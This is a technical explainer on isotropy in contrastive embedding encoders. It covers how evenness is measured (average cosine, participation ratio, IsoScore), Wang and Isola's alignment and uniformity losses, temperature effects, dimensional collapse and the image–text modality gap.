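# Isotropy as a training objective: can contrastive encoders be made to spread their embeddings evenly, and does it help?

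## What embeddings are and how to measure whether they are evenly spread

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, usually a hundred to a few thousand long. This list, a vector, is called the input's embedding. A search system, for example, embeds every document in its collection once, embeds each query as it comes in, and returns the documents whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Classifiers and clustering programs also use embeddings as input.

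Many encoders crowd their embeddings into a small part of the available space. Embeddings that favour no direction are called isotropic, and those that favour some directions are called anisotropic. For several years, researchers have tried to train encoders towards isotropy, mostly by adding a penalty for crowding to the encoder's existing loss. They hope to improve accuracy on later tasks, and sometimes also to make the encoder harder to fool. Testing whether this works requires a way to measure evenness, but "isotropy" has at least three meanings in the literature, and the two most popular measures can rank the same pair of encoders in opposite order.

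### How contrastive training arranges embeddings

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so many encoders scale every embedding to length 1. All embeddings then lie on the unit sphere, and cosine similarity equals the dot product.

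Most encoders built for search, and many built for images, are trained with a contrastive loss. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, a widely copied method for images. It makes two randomly distorted versions of each image in a batch by cropping, changing the colours and blurring. The two versions of one image form a positive pair, which the loss pulls together. Versions of different images form negative pairs, which the loss pushes apart. A batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ versions, so each version has one positive partner and $2(N-1)$ negatives, or 16,382 at the largest batch size in the paper. For text, a question and a passage that answers it can form the positive pair.

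The loss itself is older. In 2018 van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named it InfoNCE. For an embedding $z_i$ with positive partner $z_i^+$ and negatives $z_j^-$, the version in general use is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau)+\sum_j\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j^-)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner from the candidates, and the loss falls as this probability rises. The 2018 paper scored candidates with a learned matrix. SimCLR instead uses cosine similarity divided by $\tau$, called the temperature, and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still starts from that form.

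The temperature $\tau$ has a large effect on how evenly embeddings spread. In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) showed from the gradient that the push on each negative is proportional to $\exp(\cos/\tau)$. A negative at cosine 0.8 therefore gets about 20 times the push of one at 0.2 when $\tau=0.2$, and about 5,300 times when $\tau=0.07$. Because a low temperature concentrates nearly all of the push on the nearest neighbours, every neighbourhood thins out and the whole set becomes more even. Wang and Liu checked this on several image datasets with the uniformity loss, Wang and Isola's penalty on embeddings that lie close together on the unit sphere.

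But the nearest negatives to a picture of a cat are often pictures of other cats, and nothing in the loss marks them as related. If training pushes them away too hard, the encoder loses structure that later tasks need. When Wang and Liu took the temperature to its lower limit, where only the single nearest negative counts, the model learned nothing useful. At the upper limit, where all negatives count equally, it did clearly worse than ordinary contrastive training. The temperature therefore already controls evenness without an added regularizer, and the best setting is somewhere in the middle.

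One might still expect all those negatives to fill the space. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, showed that they don't. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and computed how the variance of the 128-dimensional embeddings divides among directions. In a number of directions it had dropped to practically zero. This is dimensional collapse: the embeddings differ from one another, but they leave some of the dimensions available to them unused. (In complete collapse every input gets the same vector. Negatives do prevent that.)

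Jing and colleagues traced the collapse to two causes in simplified linear networks. If the random distortions vary more along some direction than the images do, training shrinks the weights along that direction towards zero. And in a network with several layers, each singular value of the weight matrices grows in proportion to its own size, so directions that start small stay small. Whether embeddings look collapsed also depends on which layer is measured. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which is discarded after training. When the model was trained with the head, the head's output collapsed but the layer before it, which people keep, did not. That layer did collapse when the model was trained without the head.

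### Three meanings of isotropy

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the embeddings and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. People who call a set of embeddings isotropic may mean any of the following.

- **Zero mean:** $\mu\approx 0$. The embeddings have no shared offset from the origin.
- **Even covariance:** $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$. The variance is the same in every direction, and the dimensions are uncorrelated.
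- **Full uniformity:** the entire distribution looks the same from every direction. For embeddings of length 1 that means a uniform spread over the sphere. Where length is free, the usual target is a Gaussian with zero mean and covariance $\sigma^2 I$.

A fully uniform distribution has zero mean and even covariance, but a distribution can have both without being uniform. For example, 200 points in a 100-dimensional space, with one at plus 1 and one at minus 1 on each axis, have zero mean and a covariance of exactly $I/100$, yet they occupy only 200 isolated spots. Whitening, a linear transformation that gives embeddings zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, would not remove this clumping.

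Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, use "isotropy" to mean only even covariance and treat the mean as irrelevant. Much of the earlier work tested for isotropy with average cosine similarity, which depends only on the mean, as the next few lines show. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, blame flawed measures for most of the disagreement over whether isotropy helps language models. That may be too strong, but anyone comparing two papers on isotropy should first check that both measured the same property.

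### Average cosine, participation ratio and IsoScore

Average cosine similarity is what it sounds like: draw many random pairs of embeddings and average their cosines. Zero counts as even and 1 as maximally crowded. For $N$ embeddings of length 1 with mean $m$,

$$\|m\|^2=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i z_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac1N\sum_j z_j\Big)=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}z_i\cdot z_j$$

and the right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs. (The sum includes each vector paired with itself, which shifts the result by about $1/N$ at most.) Average cosine is therefore the squared length of the mean. Rearranging the embeddings around a fixed mean cannot change it.

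Vectors of length 1 have total variance $1-\|m\|^2$, so by the same identity an average cosine of 0.8 leaves a total variance of 0.2 across all the dimensions. Average cosine determines this total but not how evenly it is divided among the dimensions. Some papers report a second figure that adds less than it seems to. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports average cosine and the length of the mean vector divided by the average length as complementary measures. For embeddings of length 1, average cosine is the square of that ratio. This relation can fail only when lengths vary, as they may in the unscaled vectors of that study.

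To find out how the dimensions divide the variance, one takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the cloud's own principal axes. The participation ratio, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) defines it, is

$$PR=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

It runs from 1, when all the variance lies along one axis, to $d$, when every axis has an equal share. If $k$ axes share the variance equally and the others have none, it equals $k$.

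IsoScore looks more complicated. Rudman and colleagues rotate the cloud onto its principal axes, list the variances, rescale the list to length $\sqrt d$ (call the result $\hat\lambda$), and measure how far it lies from a list of ones:

$$\delta=\frac{\|\hat\lambda-\mathbf 1\|}{\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}},\qquad k=\frac{\big(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\big)^2}{d},\qquad \text{IsoScore}=\frac{k-1}{d-1}$$

But most of this cancels. Both lists have length $\sqrt d$, so $\|\hat\lambda-\mathbf 1\|^2=2d-2\sum_i\hat\lambda_i$, and substituting this into the formula for $k$ gives the participation ratio. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and reporting both adds no information.

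### Where the measures disagree

Embeddings can have an average cosine of zero, the ideal value, while using only a few of their dimensions. This happens when equal numbers of points lie at plus and minus 1 on each of two axes of a 100-dimensional space. The mean is zero, so the average cosine is also zero, but the participation ratio is 2 and the IsoScore is $1/99$, about 0.01. An encoder that produced these embeddings would be useless for search, since it could only sort its inputs into four groups. Averaging the squares of the cosines would reveal the problem. Half the pairs have squared cosine 1 and half have 0, so the average is ½, and its reciprocal is 2, the number of dimensions in use.

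An encoder could build every embedding as $z=\sqrt{0.8}\,e+\sqrt{0.2}\,w$, where $e$ is a fixed direction and $w$ is spread uniformly over the unit sphere in the other 99 dimensions. The average cosine is 0.8, which a reader of the older literature would call badly anisotropic. Yet the covariance is perfectly even across 99 of the 100 dimensions, and the IsoScore is $98/99$. The encoder would also work perfectly well for search, because the cosine between any two embeddings is $0.8+0.2\,(w\cdot w')$, so the offset squeezes the scores into the range from 0.6 to 1 without changing their order. It would cause problems only for someone applying a fixed cut-off, such as counting every score above 0.7 as a match.

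Real encoders do this too. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured nineteen text encoders on the pooled sentences of seven datasets. Six of them:

| Encoder | Average cosine | IsoScore | Participation ratio, as a share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
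| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 0.019 | 0.393 | 0.394 |

Average cosine and IsoScore can disagree about which model spreads its embeddings more evenly. SFR-Embedding-Mistral and E5-large were both trained contrastively, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral is more even by average cosine, but E5-large's IsoScore is four times as high. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate term for each property, and both terms are worth adopting. Average cosine measures angular uniformity (lower is more uniform), and IsoScore measures variance uniformity (higher is more uniform).

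IsoScore comes out too low when the sample is small. A sample of $n$ points can spread over at most $n-1$ dimensions, so 100 embeddings from a 768-dimensional encoder cannot score above 0.13, however evenly the encoder spreads its embeddings. Rudman and Eickhoff advise using far more points than dimensions, and they built a variant, IsoScore\*, that remains reliable on the small batches used in training. For encoders that take a written instruction along with each text, the score can also depend on the instruction. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, fed the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts to one such encoder, gte-Qwen2, with different instructions. Its IsoScore was 0.006 with instructions for clustering and 0.078 with instructions for search queries.

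### The narrow cone

Current interest in isotropy comes largely from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which studied the word vectors inside three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. None of them was a contrastive encoder. Ethayarajh drew random words from different sentences and averaged the cosines between their vectors. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer, where even the vectors of unrelated words pointed in nearly the same direction. Later papers often repeat Ethayarajh's description of the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

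Much of the apparent cone seems to have been an offset from the origin. Rudman and colleagues found that the mean of GPT-2's vectors has components ranging from about −32 to 198, and a cloud that far from the origin gives cosines near 1 whatever its shape. The vectors were still uneven, and every model they tested scored below 0.18 on IsoScore. However, IsoScore did not show the previously reported worsening from early layers to late ones.

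The cause of this crowding is still unsettled. Early on, researchers suspected uneven word frequencies, since a few words make up most of any text. However, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports the same crowding in models that read characters and in models for images and audio, so word frequency cannot fully explain it there.

### Why people want an even spread

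*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) explains that the cone is surprising because a model that keeps all its vectors in one narrow region seems to waste most of the expressive power of a high-dimensional space. This concern about capacity is reasonable for uneven covariance but weak for an offset, which used up only one dimension in the 100-dimensional example. There is also a reasonable argument against perfect evenness, since *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work showing that a fully isotropic space is not always compatible with embeddings that form clusters, which are useful for classification.

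In Parupudi's experiment, which bears directly on the capacity argument, nine of the nineteen encoders had more than 1% of their variance in a single coordinate (GPT-2 had 41%). On those nine, cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of only 0.324 with human or benchmark judgments of similarity. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised the correlation to 0.417, while removing ten random directions changed it little. On the other ten encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried real information. E5-large was among these ten, despite its average cosine of 0.7. So a few dominant directions do hurt, but a high average cosine alone is poor evidence of damage.

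Another reason is hubs, which are vectors that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. In a search system, a hub can turn up in the results of many unrelated queries (*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, 2026). Hubs are common. *GICDM* (2026) took ImageNet pictures embedded by DINOv2, an image encoder, and listed each picture's five nearest neighbours. The most frequent 1% of pictures appeared in these lists more than four times as often as the average picture, and 10% never appeared. Hubs arise partly because points near the centre of a cloud are closer to everything else. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes remedies that counter this by promoting a more uniform spread, but adds that methods which rescale the similarities do better when queries and results are of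 different kinds, such as text and images.

The choice of target distribution affects hubs. *GICDM* also found that hubs get worse with dimension in data from a standard Gaussian, which is as isotropic as data can be. A Gaussian cloud has a centre, and points closer to it tend to appear in more neighbour lists. A uniform spread over a sphere avoids this because, by symmetry, every point has the same expected number of appearances.

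The last common argument for an even spread is that uneven embeddings waste storage and computation. An embedding of 4,096 numbers at four bytes each takes 16 kilobytes, so ten million documents need about 160 gigabytes, and every comparison uses all 4,096 numbers. If the encoder effectively uses only a fraction of its dimensions, a shorter vector should work as well. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that keeping only the first quarter of the dimensions reduced accuracy very little on a range of text tasks. But when they shortened embeddings to 128 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points on clustering, while E5-large, whose IsoScore is far higher, lost about 13. An even spread could therefore help an encoder designed with short embeddings from the start, but it makes embeddings lose more accuracy if they are shortened later.

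### Scores and attacks

The standard test of an image encoder is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its embeddings, and report the classifier's accuracy on new images. SimCLR's best linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 76.5%. The probe detects only information that a linear classifier can use. In van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments, a linear classifier identified 64.6% of speech sounds, and adding one hidden layer raised that to 72.5% on the same embeddings.

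A linear probe can also compensate for unevenness. If the embeddings' covariance matrix has no zero eigenvalues, the probe's weights can undo any stretching of the space, so whitening the embeddings doesn't change which classifiers are possible, though it can change how quickly training finds a good one. Search by cosine similarity has no trained layer to correct for unevenness, so unevenness directly affects the scores.

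Search systems usually get their marks as nDCG@10, which rewards relevant documents among the first ten results, and more so near the top:

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac1Z\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $\text{rel}_r$ is the relevance of the document at rank $r$, and $Z$ is the value of the sum for the best possible ordering. With a single relevant document, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it misses the top ten. Papers usually multiply the score by 100. Some collections are much harder than others. In Li and colleagues' tests, the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 91.8 on a fact-checking set and averaged 19.4 on a set of hard web questions.

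Researchers use two kinds of attack to test whether an encoder is easy to fool. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, chosen to make a model err on $x+\delta$. For images the usual size limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, so no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A typical limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale, which most people would hardly notice. Accuracy under attack is the share of images the model still classifies correctly, and it can't be interpreted without the value of $\varepsilon$ and the name of the attack.

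In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants text in a searchable collection so that the search system returns it for many queries. Li and colleagues tune 10 or 50 passages on one set of queries, plant them among millions of others, and test the attack on different queries. Their attack success rate, ASR@20, is the share of test queries for which at least one planted passage reaches the top 20 results, so a lower rate is safer. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the encoder's weights and can use them to compute which words to swap in. Li and colleagues also test the simplest kind of black-box attack, in which the attacker lacks those weights and reuses passages built against another encoder.

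## The uniformity loss of Wang and Isola

Average cosine and IsoScore describe an already trained encoder. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proposed a measure of evenness that also works as a training loss. Researchers still use it as a measure. Nguyen (2025), in *Graph Contrastive Learning via Spectral Graph Alignment*, tracked it every two epochs while training a graph encoder. Wang and Isola also proved that the ordinary contrastive loss already favours an even spread, so it isn't obvious that an explicit penalty would help.

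### The two losses

Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of input $x$, scaled to length 1. The losses are

$$L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\text{pos}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha},\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb E_{x,y\sim\text{data}}\;e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

where $\mathbb E$ stands for an average. In the alignment loss, $x$ and $y$ form a positive pair, such as two crops of one photograph. In the uniformity loss they are two inputs drawn independently at random. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how heavily the alignment loss punishes large distances, and $t$ controls how fast the repulsion fades as two embeddings move apart. Wang and Isola's code sets both to 2 by default.

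The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2-2\cos$. With $\alpha=2$, the alignment loss is therefore 2 minus twice the average cosine of positive pairs, and the exponential in the uniformity loss equals $e^{2t\cos-2t}$. Close pairs dominate the uniformity loss because, at $t=2$, a pair of identical embeddings adds 1 to the average, while a pair at right angles adds $e^{-4}$, about 1/55 as much.

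The loss needs the exponential because a penalty on the average cosine would be minimised by any zero-mean arrangement, however clumped. Wang and Isola proved that only the uniform distribution over the sphere minimises their loss, whatever the value of $t$.

### Reading the scale at t = 2

The loss is 0 when every input gets the same embedding, and it can't go higher. If every pair has cosine 0.8, every squared distance is 0.4 and the loss is $-2\times0.4=-0.8$. In a high-dimensional space, random directions are nearly at right angles, so an even spread has squared distances near 2 and a loss near $-4$. Wang and Isola give the exact minimum in $m$ dimensions:

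$$-2t+\log\Big(1+\frac{t^2}{m/2}+\frac{t^4}{2\,(m/2)(m/2+1)}+\dots\Big)$$

| Embeddings | Uniformity loss at $t=2$ |
|---|---|
| All identical | 0 |
| Every pair at cosine 0.8 | −0.80 |
| Four equal groups, at plus and minus 1 on two axes | −1.35 |
| Even spread on a circle (2 dimensions) | −1.58 |
| Even spread in 128 dimensions | −3.94 |
| Even spread in 1,024 dimensions | −3.99 |

The four-group encoder is the useless one from the discussion of average cosine. The encoder with a large fixed offset, which would work well for search, has a uniformity loss of about −0.8. The loss therefore rates the useless encoder as more uniform. It detects clumps better than average cosine does, but it still heavily penalizes an offset that may do no harm.

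### The contrastive loss with endless negatives

Wang and Isola's main theorem concerns InfoNCE as the number of negatives, $M$, grows without limit. For a positive pair $(x,y)$ and negatives $x_j^-$, the loss splits into two pieces:

$$\ell=-\frac{f(x)\cdot f(y)}{\tau}+\log\Big(e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_j^-)/\tau}\Big)$$

The sum grows in proportion to $M$, so the loss grows like $\log M$. Subtracting $\log M$ amounts to dividing everything inside the logarithm by $M$. The positive pair's own term then shrinks to nothing, and by the law of large numbers the sum over negatives becomes an average over the whole data distribution. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, so every term is bounded, which justifies taking the limit inside the outer average. The result is

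$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\big(L_{\text{contrastive}}-\log M\big)=-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E_{\text{pos}}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big]+\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb E_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term is the alignment loss up to scaling, and it is lowest exactly when both members of every positive pair have the same embedding.

For the second term, Wang and Isola allow the embeddings to have any distribution on the sphere, show that some distribution minimises the term, and consider shifting a little weight from one part of that distribution to another. No such shift can lower the term, so the inner average must be the same at essentially every embedding. Because the inner average is constant, moving the logarithm outside the outer average doesn't change the value. This gives the uniformity loss with $t=1/(2\tau)$, plus a constant, and only an even spread minimises that loss. A temperature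 of 0.25 corresponds to $t=2$.

The proof assumes that embeddings have length 1, that the order within a positive pair doesn't matter, and that negatives come independently from the same distribution as the members of the positive pairs. It also assumes that some encoder can produce a perfectly even spread, which is impossible when the data have fewer dimensions than the sphere. On a finite training set, perfect alignment and perfect uniformity can't both hold, because a perfectly aligned encoder sends all versions of an image to one point, and finitely many points can't cover a sphere.

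The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$, but Wang and Isola's bound on it includes the term $e^{2/\tau}/M$, which can be very large at low temperature. With 65,536 negatives, as used in practice, this term is under 0.001 at $\tau=0.5$ and about 39 million at $\tau=0.07$. The true error at low temperature may well be small, but this bound doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also describes the minimum of the loss, which training need not reach. For example, SimCLR's embeddings leave some dimensions empty, although nothing in the limiting loss favours this.

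### 523 encoders

Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), 64 on NYU-Depth-V2 (indoor scenes, where the later task is to predict distances), 45 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 108 on BookCorpus (sentences from books). They used the contrastive loss, the two new losses, or weighted mixtures, and varied settings such as temperature, batch size and embedding dimension. For the ImageNet subset they adapted MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of earlier embeddings to use as negatives. For BookCorpus they used neighbouring sentences as positive pairs.

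On all four datasets, the encoders with low values of both losses did best on downstream tasks. The evidence is a set of scatter plots that include many encoders with extreme settings, which almost any sensible measure would separate from the good ones. The plots are less useful for choosing between two decent encoders.

A fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. Wang and Isola took an STL-10 encoder trained at a temperature of 2.5, which is far too high, and continued training it with the new losses. Using only one loss improved the property it targets but worsened the other property and the accuracy. When they used both losses, accuracy rose steadily.

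They then compared the best encoder trained with the contrastive loss alone against the best one trained with only alignment and uniformity:

| Data and later task | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| NYU-Depth-V2, squared error (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| ImageNet subset, accuracy | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| Full ImageNet, accuracy | 67.5% | 67.69% |
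| BookCorpus, film-review sentiment | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| BookCorpus, product-review sentiment | 83.86% | 80.95% |

The image results favour the new losses, mostly by small margins. On full ImageNet, a single run with the new losses scored about 0.2 points above the average of five contrastive runs, whose standard deviation was 0.1. On STL-10, the comparison also favoured the new losses because Wang and Isola tried several dozen weightings of them and about twenty temperatures for the contrastive loss. Only the gain of 1.8 points on the ImageNet subset looks substantial.

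On text, the new losses did clearly worse, by 3.75 and 2.91 points. Wang and Isola summarise the results on the ImageNet subset and BookCorpus together as "comparable or better", which is not a fair description of the text results. None of these experiments included adversarial perturbations, so they do not show whether the encoders with more evenly spread embeddings were harder to fool.

### Too much of either loss

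With the uniformity loss alone, the linear probe reached 20.5% on STL-10, where guessing gives 10%. The encoder had learned to scatter its inputs, which it can do without learning what is in a picture. Adding the alignment loss helped, even at a tiny weight. In the runs below, the uniformity loss has weight 1 and only the weight of the alignment loss changes.

| Weight of alignment loss | Linear-probe accuracy, STL-10 |
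|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% |
| 0.0025 | 36.3% |
| 0.025 | 57.9% |
| 0.25 | 76.8% |
| 0.75 | 80.9% |
| 1.25 | 80.8% |

Too much weight on alignment causes a different failure. If it is far higher than the weight on uniformity, every input gets the same embedding, which reduces the alignment loss to zero. According to Wang and Isola, accuracy stays fairly good and insensitive to the exact weights as long as their ratio is below about 4. Still, the first row of the table is a reason not to treat a very even encoder as an achievement in itself.

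### Temperature and tolerance

The theorem treats every unpaired input as something to push away, whether or not it is related. A perfectly even spread still allows grouping, since ten classes could each fill a tenth of the sphere, but it rules out dense clusters with empty space between them. The uniformity loss does not reward an encoder for placing two images of cats close together, so any such grouping has to come from the positive pairs and from the network's tendency to map similar inputs to nearby points.

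Wang and Liu call the resulting conflict the uniformity-tolerance dilemma, where tolerance means leaving related inputs close together. The temperature sets the balance, and a poor choice can greatly reduce accuracy. In Wang and Isola's STL-10 runs with the contrastive loss alone, linear-probe accuracy was 68.1% at a temperature of 0.005, 75.5% at 0.07, 80.5% at 0.19, 76.7% at 0.5 and 55.8% at 5.

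In these runs, adding the uniformity loss to the contrastive loss with weight 1 raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.1% at a temperature of 0.5. The best temperature reached 80.5% without the uniformity loss, so most of the gain made up for a poor temperature. Doubling the weight of the uniformity loss lowered accuracy to 78.1%. At temperatures of 0.07 and 0.1, where the contrastive loss already spreads embeddings strongly, the uniformity loss added only about 1.2 points.

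Wang and Liu expect a real solution to come from modelling how inputs are related. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) attributes the problem to the fixed temperature and replaces it with one that adapts to the model. Evenness is not a goal in itself in either approach.

### Collapse that the loss hardly notices

The table of values at $t=2$ supports a serious objection to the loss, which is that it barely penalizes empty dimensions. An even spread scores −3.94 in 128 dimensions and −3.99 in 1,024. Because the loss depends only on distances between embeddings, an encoder with 1,024 dimensions that spreads its embeddings evenly over 128 of them and leaves the other 896 empty also scores −3.94. On a scale of 4, that is only about 0.05 worse than an even spread over all 1,024.

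Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, make this objection in a more general form. They list four properties that a measure of uniformity should have:

- It should not depend on the order of the samples.
- It should not change when every sample is duplicated.
- It should register redundant features.
- It should register dimensional collapse.

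By their analysis, the 2020 loss has only the first. If an encoder outputs every coordinate twice and rescales to length 1, all cosines stay the same, so the loss doesn't register the redundancy. Duplicate embeddings change the loss when the average leaves out each embedding's pairing with itself, as it did in Wang and Isola's experiments. For 100 embeddings at right angles to one another, the loss is then −4. Adding a second copy of each raises it to −3.76, although the distribution hasn't changed. This increase is over four times the effect of emptying 896 dimensions.

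Fang and colleagues propose a replacement based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the mass of one distribution to turn it into another. A simple case shows why such a distance can detect collapse. Between a Gaussian with the embeddings' mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and a perfectly even Gaussian with covariance $I/m$, the squared distance is

$$W^2=\|\mu\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+1-\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{1/2}$$

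For embeddings of length 1, this distance ranges from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete collapse. If the embeddings fill $k$ of $m$ dimensions evenly, it equals $2-2\sqrt{k/m}$, which is 1.29 for 128 dimensions out of 1,024. This collapse moves the distance by about 65% of its range, compared with about 1% for the uniformity loss.

Fang and colleagues report that adding their measure to existing training methods reduced dimensional collapse and consistently improved results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both datasets contain very small images, so this is limited evidence about large encoders. A distance computed only from the mean and covariance can also miss clumps. It gives a perfect 0 to the 200 isolated points from the earlier example, which whitening could not improve. The uniformity loss does detect the clumping, giving those points −3.77, against −3.92 for an even spread in the same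 space. Ruling out both clumps and empty dimensions therefore requires both kinds of measure.

### When the 2020 result holds

Later theory has looked at how alignment and uniformity fit together on finite data. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, proved that in a training set of $n$ items, perfect alignment becomes impossible once the average cosine of negative pairs falls below $-1/(n-1)$. The reason fits in one line. If both versions of each item share one embedding $u_i$, and $\bar c$ is the average cosine between different items, then

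$$0\le\Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2=n+n(n-1)\,\bar c$$

so $\bar c\ge-1/(n-1)$. A loss that pushes the average any lower must pull the two versions of an item apart. Some contrastive losses do this, namely ones that compare first versions only with second versions, and Lee and colleagues show that including negatives from the same set of versions mitigates the problem. For a million images, though, the threshold is about −0.000001. An encoder can get its average cosine down to zero without reaching this limit. (In small batches the similarities of negative pairs also vary more, which their analysis links to worse embeddings.)

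Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, revise the picture more deeply. They describe the embeddings by a density $\rho$ on the sphere and give each location $z$ a cost $U(z)$, which is lower where positive pairs are better aligned. With many negatives and a low temperature, the contrastive loss for a single encoder then comes close to

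$$\frac1\tau\int U(z)\,\rho(z)\,dz-H(\rho)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the density is. For a fixed $U$ there is exactly one minimiser, with $\rho(z)$ proportional to $e^{-U(z)/\tau}$. If $U$ is the same everywhere, this is the uniform distribution and Wang and Isola's result returns. If alignment is better in some regions than in others, the embeddings gather in the good regions and spread out only within them. A difference of 0.1 in $U$ makes the density about 4 times as high at $\tau=0.07$. In this account uniformity is a tie-breaker among well-aligned solutions, and does not pull against alignment across the whole sphere.

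This seems to contradict the finding that lower temperatures make embeddings more even. But Cai and colleagues hold $U$ fixed when they solve for the density, and a real encoder's $U$ changes during training. If training aligns positive pairs equally well everywhere, the landscape is flat and the even spread is the solution at any temperature.

### The gap between images and text

Wang and Isola's theorem assumes that both members of a positive pair come from the same distribution and pass through the same encoder. CLIP and similar systems break this assumption by training an image encoder and a text encoder together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) writes out the standard loss for such systems. An image's negatives in this loss are the captions of other images, so the loss doesn't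 directly push images away from each other.

Cai and colleagues work out what this changes. With a single encoder, the repulsive part of the loss compares the density $\rho$ with itself, which leaves $-H(\rho)$. With two encoders, it compares the image density $\rho_1$ with the text density $\rho_2$:

$$-H_\times(\rho_1,\rho_2)=-H(\rho_1)-D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_1\,\|\,\rho_2)$$

Here $H_\times$ is cross-entropy and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. Because $D_{\text{KL}}$ has a minus sign, training can lower the loss by spreading the image embeddings out or by moving them to regions with little text. The other half of the loss has the same effect on the text embeddings. The alignment term pulls each image towards its own caption, and if every image matched its caption perfectly, the two densities would coincide. But captions fit many images and images fit many captions,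 so alignment stays imperfect and the two sets of embeddings can settle in separate regions. Researchers had already observed this separation in CLIP and call it the modality gap.

The gap is a failure of angular uniformity. If the image embeddings and the text embeddings were each spread evenly, both means would be zero and would coincide. When the means are a distance $g$ apart, at least one of them has length $g/2$ or more, so the embeddings in that set have an average cosine of $g^2/4$ or more. For example, a distance of 0.8 implies an average cosine of at least 0.16 in one of the sets.

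Cai and colleagues tested their account on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, using OpenCLIP models, which are openly available relatives of CLIP. Models that were about equally good at matching images with captions had quite different gaps, so good retrieval doesn't require a small gap. In a second experiment, they replaced some captions with those of other images containing an object of the same category. For both models they tried, replacing more captions worsened retrieval and widened the gap. This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that mismatched captions weaken the pull between images and captions.

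An obvious remedy is to apply a uniformity loss to each encoder separately, since two evenly spread sets of embeddings have the same mean. Wang and Isola did this in their BookCorpus runs, where they adapted a method with two different sentence encoders and summed a uniformity loss for each. Dropping the contrastive loss in those runs lowered accuracy by three to four points, but the experiment changed too much at once to tell whether the separate losses caused the drop.

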